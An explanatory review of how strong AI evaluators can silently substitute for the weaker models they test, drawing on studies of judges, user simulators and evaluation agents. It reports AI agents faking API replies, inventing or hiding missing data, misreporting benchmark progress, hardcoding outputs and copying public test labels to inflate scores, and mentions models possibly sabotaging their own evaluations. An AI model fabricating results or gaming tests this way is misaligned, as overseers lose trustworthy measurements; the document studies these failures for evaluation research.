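# Strong AI evaluators that fill in for the weaker models they test

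## What does it mean for an evaluator to fill in for the model it tests?

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and records how many it gets right, or how often it behaves in some way that matters to its developers. Companies and governments use the results to compare models, to judge whether a new one is dangerous, and to steer training. People used to do most of the marking, but language models now do a large share of it. They also write test questions, run the tests, play human users and summarise the results.

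The evaluator is often a stronger model than the one it tests. This is mostly sensible, since a weak grader misses a lot. But a stronger evaluator can do part of the task itself, and the score then partly measures the evaluator's ability rather than the tested model's.

The *target model* is the model whose ability or behaviour an evaluation is meant to measure. An *evaluator* is any model that runs, writes, simulates or grades part of the evaluation. *Substitution* happens when the evaluator's knowledge or work stands in for the target model's and nobody reports it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells testers to define the "measurement construct", the specific capability they want to measure, before they run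 anything. When substitution happens, the final score no longer reliably measures that capability.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether a small, cheap model can handle customers' return requests. An existing evaluation of this kind, τ²-bench from the company Sierra, has a model serve simulated customers using a shop's software and checks whether it follows the shop's policies.

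Somebody first has to write the test items: the customers' problems, the shop's rules, and, for each problem, a *reference answer* that the grader will use as the answer key. If a strong model writes them, it can put its own reasoning into the wording. A request that already explains why the customer qualifies for a refund but not for free shipping leaves the small model little to work out. The evaluator's mistakes also end up in the items and can lower scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites one in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair.

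Next, code has to send each item to the target model and collect its output. AI agents increasingly write this code. In *A2Eval* (2026), a system for testing models that act in physical environments, one agent writes the code that runs the target model and another writes the code that scores it. Both use error messages to revise their code until it runs. Such code often breaks. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), an evaluation-writing agent failed in 14 of 40 cases when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 15 of 40 when it used the smaller Haiku 4.5. Repairs are more worrying than crashes, which are at least visible. An agent told to get the pipeline working could write the target model's missing answers itself, and the results file would look the same.

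A model, called a *user simulator*, also plays the retailer's customers. It might volunteer the order number that the small model should have asked for, or point out an error before it does harm. If a model plays the retailer's database as well, it might accept a garbled request and return what a correct request would have returned.

Then the evaluation has to extract the answer from the small model's reply. A tutorial for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, shows a strict method in which code searches for a line that begins with "ANSWER:" and marks the item wrong if there is none. If a model does the extraction instead, it can finish a reply that the small model left half-finished. Extraction matters even without such help. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of method alone can move scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems,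 by up to 10 points.

At the grading stage, an evaluator called the *judge* compares the target model's answer (the *candidate answer*) with the reference answer. The judge may solve the problem itself to decide whether the candidate answer is right, and it can then credit the target model with steps that only the judge took. The judge doesn't have to be a stronger model. In *Inspect*'s basic model-graded scorer, the target model grades its own answers unless the user specifies another model.

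Finally, an evaluator may fill in for the model when it reports the results. It may read the logs, drop the broken runs, compute averages and write the summary, and it has to decide how to count missing data. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which tests language models as companies in a disrupted supply chain, shows how this can go wrong, although ordinary software filled the gaps there. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to the model DeepSeek failed. The environment treated each failed call as an order of zero and logged a rule violation, so infrastructure failures counted as bad decisions by the model. The experimenters caught this and now count failed calls separately. They recommend that every multi-agent evaluation distinguish an agent's decisions from cases where it made none.

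### What counts as substitution and what does not

One can identify substitution by checking whether the target model's output for an item earns the mark on its own. If it does not, and the mark came from something the evaluator knew or did, the evaluator substituted for the target.

Help that the report discloses does not count as filling in. In one *Inspect* tutorial, the target model may ask for a hint and receives one from the item's stored data. The score measures the model's performance with hints available, which is fine if it is labeled that way. The International Network's guide likewise lets testers use a language model to improve the prompts, provided they document each change and keep the items for the final score separate.

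"Silently" therefore refers to the report. The logs may fully record what the evaluator did, but a reader who sees only the score won't know. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) broke the tools of AI agents on 30 tasks and sorted their final answers into correct, fabricated and honest failure, where honest failure meant saying the data was unavailable or giving no result. Those agents were the ones under test, but the same categories work for evaluators. An evaluator that records "no response from the target model" has failed honestly, while one that enters a plausible answer instead has substituted.

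Other problems with evaluators are easy to confuse with this one. A judge may prefer answers in its own style, which researchers call self-preference. The judge then misgrades the answers, but the target model still wrote all of them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about the safety assessment of an Anthropic model, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That is a reason to trust their verdicts less, but not evidence that they did the tested model's work.

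Cheating is a different problem because the target model itself produces the misleading result. The International Network's guide lists examples such as searching for benchmark answers online, deleting failing test assertions and finding solution files in the test environment. Cutting off internet access and sealing the test environment help prevent such cheating, but they don't stop a judge from filling in a missing step.

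Sabotage requires an evaluator with the goal of producing a false result. Anthropic raised this possibility in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which disclosed that staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure and analyse results. The company was concerned that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it, but did not think the risk significant in this case because it had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Substitution doesn't require misaligned goals, so evidence that a model is well aligned does little to rule it out. An agent trying to be useful will fix a broken run, and a judge trying to be fair will interpret a garbled answer generously.

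### How much it moves a score

Let *p* be the target model's true accuracy, the share of items it would get right alone. Suppose the evaluator answers a share *r* of the items itself, with accuracy *q*. If those items are typical of the whole set, the reported score *s* is

*s* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*

If a target model has *p* = 0.40 and an evaluator with *q* = 0.95 answers one item in five (*r* = 0.20), the target model contributes 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 to the score and the evaluator contributes 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The total is 0.51, which is 11 points above the target model's own 0.40. The change equals *r*(*q* − *p*), so it is negative if the evaluator is worse at the task than the target model.

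The assumption about typical items probably understates the damage, because an evaluator has the most reason to step in where the target model's output is missing or broken. If the target model would have failed all of those items, it keeps its full 0.40 and the evaluator adds 0.19, for a total of 0.59.

Grading errors need a second formula. Let *f* be the *false pass rate*, the share of failed items that the evaluation marks as passed, and *g* the *false fail rate*, the share of correct items that it marks as failed. Then

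*s* = *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the correct work that gets through and the second is the failed work that gets through with it. With *f* = 0.30 and *g* = 0.05, two models with true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.40 come out like this:

| True accuracy | Correct items passed | Failed items passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

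The weaker model gained 16 points and the stronger one 2, which narrowed the gap between them from 40 points to 26. The weaker model gained more because it had three times as many failed items that the judge could mark as correct.

The gap between two models' scores shrinks by the same factor whatever their true accuracies, as long as both models face the same *f* and *g*. Rearranging the formula gives *s* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the first *f*, so the measured gap is (1 − *f* − *g*) times the true gap. In the example the factor is 0.65. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the same result and recommend choosing judges by this factor, which statisticians call Youden's J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that scores are too high for models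 with a true accuracy below *f*/(*f* + *g*), about 0.86 in the example, and too low for models above it. A tester who knows *f* and *g* can also solve the formula for *p* to estimate it.

The first formula is a special case of the second. An evaluator that answers a share *r* of typical items itself produces a false pass rate of *rq* and a false fail rate of *r*(1 − *q*). The earlier example is equivalent to a grader with *f* = 0.19 and *g* = 0.01. So a tester cannot tell from error rates alone, even a high *f*, whether the judge was careless or the evaluator answered items itself.

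The error rates in the worked example are milder than those of one language-model checker cited by Gupta and Joshi. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, that checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, which would cut any gap roughly in half. A rule-based checker on the same problems passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones. Other judges and other tasks give very different numbers.

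If *f* and *g* differ between the two models, the ranking can flip. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and a second judge made nearly the same mistake. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen's.

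*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which random error reduces, and validity, which systematic error reduces. When an evaluator fills in for the model it tests, the error is mostly systematic. A judge that fills in the same missing step every time gives consistent but wrong scores, and a larger test makes the result more precise without correcting it.

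### Where the error does harm

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. With the error rates above, a model that gets nothing right still scores 0.30, and a perfect one scores only 0.95. If the threshold is 0.50, the model with a true accuracy of 0.40 crosses it under either formula. For a dangerous capability, that is a false alarm, which is burdensome but tolerable. An understated score is worse, since even a perfect model would never reach a threshold above 0.95. Small shifts in score matter most when a model is near a threshold, as some are. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached its preset benchmark thresholds for easily ruling out the next safety level on autonomous AI research, and it based its decision about that level mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey.

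In a safety test, a pass usually means that the model behaved well, so a false pass hides the misbehavior the test is meant to find. If a model misbehaves on 10% of items and the judge catches a fifth of those cases, the reported failure rate will be 2%. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one batch it reported no failures, and the study argues that nobody can bound the true rate from a reported zero without independent human labels. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many violations a judge misses. Collot and colleagues describe two candidate judges for detecting safety violations, tested on 1,000 labelled examples of which 83 were violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the one with 85% accuracy missed 20.

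When an evaluator's grades are used as training rewards, its errors affect what the model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason, an automatic checker grades each answer and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The factor (1 − *f* − *g*) also multiplies the learning signal here. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that while this factor is positive, random errors mainly slow learning, and that once the factor reaches zero, learning fails. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced that boundary.

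False passes that a model can learn to trigger are more destructive than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on math problems using a judge that gave only pass or fail. Five of the ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge had been passing.

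## Do agents that run evaluations answer in place of the target model?

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example asks a coding agent to run the whole test, which means sending 200 return requests to the small model, saving the replies and scoring them. The agent doesn't have the access key for the small model, so every call fails. It could stop and report this, or it could write 200 plausible replies itself, save them under the small model's name and score them. Nothing technical prevents the second option, because the agent has the questions, the file format and a good idea of how a customer-service reply reads.

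The score would then be the agent's own accuracy. A partial failure is harder to notice. If 10% of calls time out at random and the agent fills in only those replies, the small model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.455. Counting the lost calls as wrong answers lowers it to 0.36. Excluding them keeps the score at about 0.40, and the report can state how many were excluded.

In *My AI Agent Told Me the Benchmark Was Complete*, software engineer Gajvoronski describes a case that came close to an agent answering for the target model. He had asked an agent to compare GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The agent reported that two of the tasks were complete and scored, and that GLM-5.1 was slow at debugging. But the session had no access key, and no request had reached any of the models. Gajvoronski found out when he asked for the final report and it came back empty. The agent had invented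 the progress, not the models' replies. One anecdote also can't show how common this is.

No published study seems to have measured how often agents evaluating another model write that model's answers themselves. The evidence comes from agents that do other work and find that a model, file or tool they need is missing.

### Faked calls to a required model

The nearest match is *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which tests whether AI agents doing scientific work will admit that they can't complete a task. It has 33 scenarios, three for each of eleven kinds of misconduct. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each scenario once, for a total of 231 runs. Each model could run code, use a shell, and read and write files. The researchers labelled the runs by hand, checking each report and its log against a predefined list of violations. They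 did not measure how often two annotators agreed.

Annotators marked 36 runs (15.6%) as "Fail", which means explicit misconduct. "Flawed" means that they saw no misconduct but found the work unsound or incomplete. The headline figure of 34.2% includes the Flawed runs, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

Two scenarios required the agent to call a particular model. In one, it had to send interview excerpts to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for thematic analysis and save the full response to a file. In the other, it had to send security incident reports to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the Anthropic scenario, Qwen3.5 had no access key. It wrote a complete reply in the format of Anthropic's API, including a message identifier and usage statistics, and delivered the thematic analysis as if Claude had produced it. This is almost the same as the retailer's problem, except that Claude was not being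 graded.

Yang and colleagues report that six of the seven models replaced a required call with a mock. They attribute this to "seven" scenarios in the category of tool-constraint violations, but their design and appendix list only three, and the third concerns genomics software. The figure of six therefore counts models and can't be converted into a share of runs.

The annotators rated 7 of the category's 21 runs as Fail and 13 as Flawed, and the remaining run was neither. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi had two Fails each and GLM had one. Claude, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had none, although at least eight of their nine runs were Flawed. Many of the agents in those Flawed runs probably also used a substitute but admitted it, because the checklist for the two model-call scenarios counts a substitute as fabrication only when the report claims the real call took place.

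### Making up data and admitting it

A follow-up experiment separates the two acts more clearly. It used the three scenarios in which the agent must write a report from an empty or badly incomplete file. Yang and colleagues ran each of the seven models three times on each scenario, for 63 runs, under two prompts. The first prompt forbade "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty" and required a tool call in every response until the report was finished. The second prompt omitted those instructions.

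| Outcome | With completion pressure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Agent made synthetic data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The pressure hardly affected whether agents made up data, but it greatly affected whether they admitted it. Among the runs with synthetic data, the share in which agents hid it fell from 36% to 6%.

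The average of 57.1% combines results that differed sharply by scenario and model. One scenario included a real week of electricity data, enough for a limited analysis, and under pressure no model invented anything there. In the other two scenarios, six models made up data in every run, while GPT-5.2 never did. (Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that all seven models did so, but their tables of runs contradict this.) The result rests on a few combinations of model and scenario, repeated with the randomness turned down, so the exact percentages could change a good deal with other scenarios.

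The experiment also did not cover the faked model calls. Those all came from runs with the pressure in place, and nobody has tested whether agents would disclose them more often without it. Yang and colleagues adapted their prompt from an existing benchmark for research agents, and a tester who wants an evaluation to run overnight might well write similar instructions.

Disclosure also helps less in an evaluation than in a research report. An agent may note in its summary that it simulated 30 replies but leave them unmarked in the file of replies. A person or another agent who computes averages from that file won't see the note. Yang and colleagues observed something similar within single reports, where agents often admitted a limitation in a separate section but left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged.

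### Broken tools and failed runs

Older models hid failures far more often in a larger set of tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven agents 200 tasks that involved reading, finding or downloading a file, then broke the tools or supplied the wrong material. When an agent could not open the file it needed, it failed to mention this in 62.5% of cases on average, with rates from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

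Some tasks asked the agent to download a document and answer a question about it, but there was no download tool. In 22% of cases on average, the agents wrote the document themselves, saved it locally and gave no hint that it was synthetic. When the document did not exist, the average was 45%. These figures exclude fabrications that the judge model counted as honest because something in the file or the reply suggested that the document was a placeholder. An agent that invents replies for a target model that did not respond, and saves them in a results file, would be doing much the same thing.

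In another group of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but there was a readable one with a similar name beside it. In 54% of cases, the agents answered from the wrong file without mentioning the switch. An evaluation agent could similarly find the target model unavailable and send the questions to another model. The replies would be real and so would the calls in the log, but the score would belong to the wrong model.

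Agents also cover up failures in their own code. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the computations in 30 published physics papers. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then generated the output files from simple formulas or fixed values, although the instructions forbade hardcoded outputs. For one problem about quantum many-body systems, it built most of the required program but drew the figures from exponential curves with hardcoded decay constants. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often agents did this, but they found it mostly where the data were least accurate.

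Invented output can lower a score as well as raise it. *From FAIR to AWARE*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, reports that after a download failed, agents put random numbers in variables whose names suggested model output. If an evaluation agent gave random answers on a multiple-choice test with four options, it would get about a quarter of the items right, and a good target model would seem no better than chance.

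*AgentAM* (2026) tested an agent that advises on a metal 3D-printing process and normally consults a trained model to predict the results. When the connection to that model was silently broken, 80.4% of runs contained a tool call that the agent had only written out as text. In 62.9% of runs the agent stopped there, so the user would have received raw markup and could easily have spotted the failure. Under a neutral prompt the fake calls disappeared, but the problem became harder to see. In 90% of answers to 505 requests for model output, the agent still gave predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings, and it never mentioned that no model was available. Only 5% of the answers presented these as coming from a model or database, but in an evaluation the results file would already have the target model's name on it, so the agent's answers could pass as the target's without any such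 claim.

### Test answers in the small model's prompt

An agent can also supply answers without writing any of the target model's replies. Suppose a developer's small model sorts messages into spam and not spam, and it gets 40 of 50 test messages right. The developer asks a coding agent to add ten examples to the model's prompt. If the agent adds the ten messages that the model got wrong, with their correct labels, the model can copy those labels from its prompt. The score can then reach 50 out of 50 without any improvement in accuracy on new messages. Coding assistants sometimes do this even when the user has asked for new examples.

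The small model writes every output itself in this case, so neither the replies nor a log of the calls will look wrong. The tester has to compare the prompt with the test items, or try the model on messages the agent has never seen.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, measured a similar behavior in agents that train models instead of prompting them. Thirteen coding agents worked on 34 machine-learning tasks involving tables, text or images. Each workspace contained a labeled public test set, and the researchers hid a private one. After every round, the agent received its latest public score and a request to improve it, for up to 30 rounds.

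In 403 of the 1,326 runs, the agent used the public labels to raise the score at least once. The two main methods were copying the labels, found in 52.6% of the rounds where this happened, and training the model on them, found in 47.0%. Copying is the clearest case of substitution, because the trained model no longer has to predict anything. Training on the labels is more like the spam prompt, because the model still makes the predictions but has been trained on the answers.

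The effect on scores can be large. In a preliminary test on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on the public set in all ten runs, while average accuracy on the hidden data stayed near 81%.

When users were more insistent, the behaviour first appeared in round 4 on average, compared with round 20 under weaker pressure. In a separate comparison, explicitly banning such shortcuts cut the share of runs with the behaviour from 100% to 8.3%. A ban is an easy precaution, but one run in twelve is still a lot if nobody checks the runs.

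Chen and colleagues found that stronger agents exploited labels more often. Agents' ranking by their best results on the private data had a correlation of 0.77 with their rate of offences after five rounds. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, by contrast, Claude and GPT-5.2 had the fewest Fails, with one and two out of 33, while Kimi had twelve. The results may differ because exploiting labels takes some skill with code, whereas any agent can make up a reply. Either way, a tester can't assume that a more capable agent will be more honest.

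### Why agents fill the gap

Completion pressure is the explanation supported by the best experiment, but it explains only part of the behaviour. Removing the pressure made agents more open about having invented responses but didn't change how often they invented them, so something else must cause the invention.

One possible explanation is that evaluation code usually requires an answer in a fixed format for every item, with no obvious place to record that the model did not respond. Guo and colleagues tested this by removing the format requirement from their file-reading tasks. The share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

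Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even larger effect by adding to the format. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. In 14.10% of 688 cases, the model either asserted a value it did not have or gave a false reason for declining. When they added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, the rate fell to 0.87%, with 92 cases improving and one getting worse.

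The same change might work for an agent that collects replies from a target model, though nobody appears to have tried it. Giving an agent a way to quit is not always enough. The agents in *SciIntegrity-Bench* had a command for quitting an impossible task, but their instructions described quitting as a project failure.

How the failure looks to the agent also matters. When Sethi and colleagues had the tool return an explicit error, the model was never dishonest under the same prompt. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, the model was dishonest 45.3% of the time. The rate was 8.1% for an empty result and 3.5% for a truncated one. A target model that returns an empty reply with a success code is therefore riskier than one that refuses the connection.

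*SilentProbe* (2026) tested an agent with real data services. In 94 cases a query returned no rows and no error, and the agent made up a figure in 12% of them, though most of the answers included some hedging.

Clear errors don't solve the problem in longer tasks, however. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' experiments returned error messages, but the agents still didn't report most failures. A missing access key is also a clear signal. The results may differ because Sethi and colleagues posed a single question with a single source of information, while the other agents had several steps to complete and other ways to produce something that looked like an answer. Guo and colleagues saw logs in which the agent's code had printed that it found no value, but the final reply gave a specific number.

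Training is a plausible deeper cause. Guo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues argue that developers reward models for responses that look helpful and complete, so that stopping counts as failing. Neither group trained a model to test this. Differences between models suggest that training matters, since GPT-5.2 made up no data under the same prompts that led six other models to do so. According to Guo and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically against deception. GPT-5 never hid a failure when the requested document did not exist, but it hid 62.5% of failures to open a file.

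Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents also fabricate because they lose track of their instructions over a long run. They saw agents resort to fixed values after many rounds of debugging, long after reading the rule against it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for the general idea. Its agents worked on a research question for six days, and they acknowledged rules about time and paper length early on but later ignored them. Still, this can't be the main cause of fabrication, because the dishonest answers that Sethi and colleagues recorded came within a few turns. Nobody has yet compared how often the same agent fabricates early and late in a run.

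Sometimes the fault lies partly in the software around the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the share of wrong runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. In much of this fabrication, the model wrote a tool call and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. The model had no result to read, so it stated the one it expected. With a different interface, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-14B made real tool calls rose from 61% to 93.5%. In an evaluation, the software should wait for the target model's reply before letting the agent continue.

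### Newer models and supervised agents

None of these studies gives a rate for the leading models of late 2026, and the older figures probably overstate the problem for those models. The best-known figure comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for AI research agents, which found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of inspected cases. Invalid results include honest mistakes, and the agents tested are now more than a year old.

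More recent work suggests that agents may misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers that nine AI agents had written for a benchmark on which only 21 of 135 papers passed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In a comparison of several models, the equivalent error would be to report one model's score under another's name. That would be just as misleading as an invented score, and searching the files for the number would not catch it.

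Agents can also recognise fabrication when asked for it directly. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a prompt told agents to change a recorded accuracy from 0.710 to 0.850 because the result contradicted a hypothesis. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 refused and left the file unchanged. These refusals are reassuring about deliberate fraud, but less reassuring about whether an agent would fill in a target model's missing reply to finish an evaluation.

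The most encouraging evidence about newer agents comes from Kirgis and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.8 run two research projects, with one agent directing others, and gave each project $3,000 of model use. The projects included hundreds of experiments. The researchers reviewed the logs and code and found no case in which the directing agent had misrepresented results to make the paper more convincing. It tended to give up attractive claims when the data did not support them. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative result.

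The agents working under the directing agent were less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which one of them invented or misrepresented a result. The directing agent had instructions to double-check their work, and it caught all five before they reached the final draft. Without those instructions, some of the five might have ended up in the papers. Two projects are too few to estimate a rate, and the count would not include any misreport that both the directing agent and the researchers missed. But the arrangement resembles a large automated evaluation, in which one agent assigns the test runs and others report the results.

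## Can a strong model write answers or tests at a weaker model's level?

An agent that fills in a target model's missing replies could try to write them as the target would. If it did this perfectly, the score would be correct, even though nobody had tested the target. An evaluator that writes test questions needs a similar skill, because it must judge which questions will be hard for the target. Strong models can lower their general level on request to some extent, but they are bad at reproducing the mistakes of a particular model or student.

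### Imitating an older model

In 2026 an independent researcher spent a day testing whether newer models could imitate older ones. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered multiple-choice maths problems and short factual questions as if they were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or another older model. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researcher focused on questions that the older model had got wrong, because a strong model can match most of the older model's right answers just by answering correctly.

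GPT-4o chose a wrong option on 105 of the maths problems. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT 5.4 chose the same wrong option on 24 of them. When prompted to predict GPT-4o's likely errors first, it matched on 52. It switched from the correct option to GPT-4o's wrong one on 33 problems and away from GPT-4o's answer on 5.

Random mistakes would probably not have produced this result. Each problem had four options, so a random wrong choice has one chance in three of matching GPT-4o's. GPT 5.4 had not matched on 81 problems at first, and getting all of them wrong at random would have added about 27 matches. GPT 5.4 seems to have predicted, to some extent, which wrong answers were tempting.

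The prompt made GPT 5.4 answer like a weaker model in general, not like GPT-4o in particular. The researcher tested this by changing only the name of the model to imitate in the prompt. The test counted only items on which the two named models had given different answers, since a faithful imitator should usually change its answer there. GPT 5.4 kept the same answer on 197 of 211 such items (93.4%), and Opus did so on 202 of 209 (96.6%).

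Opus also imitated the older model poorly on the maths problems because, when asked to predict its errors, Opus usually predicted that the older model would solve the problem and then gave the correct answer itself. It more readily gave wrong answers on the factual questions. Its error rate on the questions the older models had missed rose by 7 to 9 points when the prompt asked for the older model's first instinct.

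This was a small study, and choosing one of four letters is much easier than writing a convincing customer-service reply. The main result also leaves out the questions that GPT-4o got right. A prompt that makes a model err more often on all questions would produce more matching wrong answers but fewer matching right ones.

A model's level also depends on whether it reasons before answering. Haiku 3 solved 37.6% of the maths problems when it answered immediately and 84.8% when it reasoned in writing first. GPT 5.4 solved 74.4% without reasoning, less than the older Haiku 3 solved with reasoning.

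If the retailer's agent wrote missing replies "as the small model would", the score might well be lower than the agent's own, but it would reflect the agent's idea of small models in general. If the retailer were comparing two small models, the agent would probably write nearly the same replies for both, hiding part of the difference between them.

### Imitating a struggling student

Education researchers have studied a similar problem on a larger scale. Exam boards want to test new questions without recruiting students, and records of past exams show how real students did.

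Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told 21 models to answer as weak, average or strong students. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT. These roles typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the weak-student role, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT maths, while GPT-4.1's rose from 89.5% to 90.6% on the medical questions. The prompts were short and included no examples of student mistakes, so better prompts might have a larger effect.

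Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test for grades 4, 8 and 12. With the longest prompt, the model first decided whether an average student in that grade would get the question right and, if not, picked the most plausible wrong answer. More detailed prompts changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades.

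The best results come from simulating a whole class. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models play 300 students at four skill levels and answer NAEP maths questions. They compared the share of simulated students who got each question right with the share of real students who did. The correlation reached 0.82 for grade 12 when they combined three of Google's Gemma models.

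Models that were worse at maths tended to simulate students better. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions itself, and its simulated classes had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with real ones. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93%, but its correlations were only 0.51 to 0.62. This suggests that a strong evaluator may be a poor stand-in for a weak target.

A high correlation also doesn't mean the simulated class was at the right level. If its success rate were 20 points too high on every question, the correlation would still be perfect. The simulated students also often made different mistakes from real students. Their most common wrong answer matched real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing.

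Free-form answers bring further problems. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation needs an explicit "epistemic boundary" that specifies which concepts and strategies the student has and which misconceptions shape the student's errors.

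Some evidence suggests that this kind of guidance helps. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison between GPT-4's bugs and those of real students. GPT-4 did not produce a plausible mix of bugs without guidance, but it did better when researchers told it which errors were common and how often they occurred. To give an evaluator the same information about a target model, a tester would have to run the target and record its errors, which would leave little reason to imitate it.

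### Predicting which questions are hard

A test writer only has to know roughly which questions the target will miss, without reproducing the target's mistakes. Li and colleagues asked models to rate the difficulty of each question and compared the ratings with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, ahead of the stronger GPT-5 with 0.34.

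One likely reason is that the models found most of the questions easy. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for humans, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. The models' difficulty ratings were also only slightly better than chance at identifying the questions the models themselves got wrong.

Newer models are somewhat better at this. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) found a correlation of 0.443 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5 on the full set of 667. Even at 0.44, a model ranks many questions in the wrong order. They also found that open models usually did better when asked which of two questions was harder than when asked to rate each one.

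Those studies all concern human test-takers. When the test-taker is a model, running another model may work better than asking a strong one to estimate difficulty. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rank questions about contracts by how likely other models were to get them wrong. The ranking put a question that GPT-5.6-terra missed above one it answered correctly about 81.5% of the time. In a larger set, the top-ranked 23% of questions contained an estimated 66% of GPT-5.6-terra's errors.

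The method needs answer keys, and it doesn't separate hard questions from bad ones. One of the study's authors answered 27 of the questions from the source without seeing the keys, and the study classed 14 of them as invalid or insufficiently supported.

### Behaviour tests written by models

Models were writing tests well before they could run whole evaluations. The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which tested for tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a desire to acquire resources. A language model wrote large numbers of short questions, each labelled with the answer that would show the behaviour. Another model filtered out weak examples. Crowdworkers checked a sample and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

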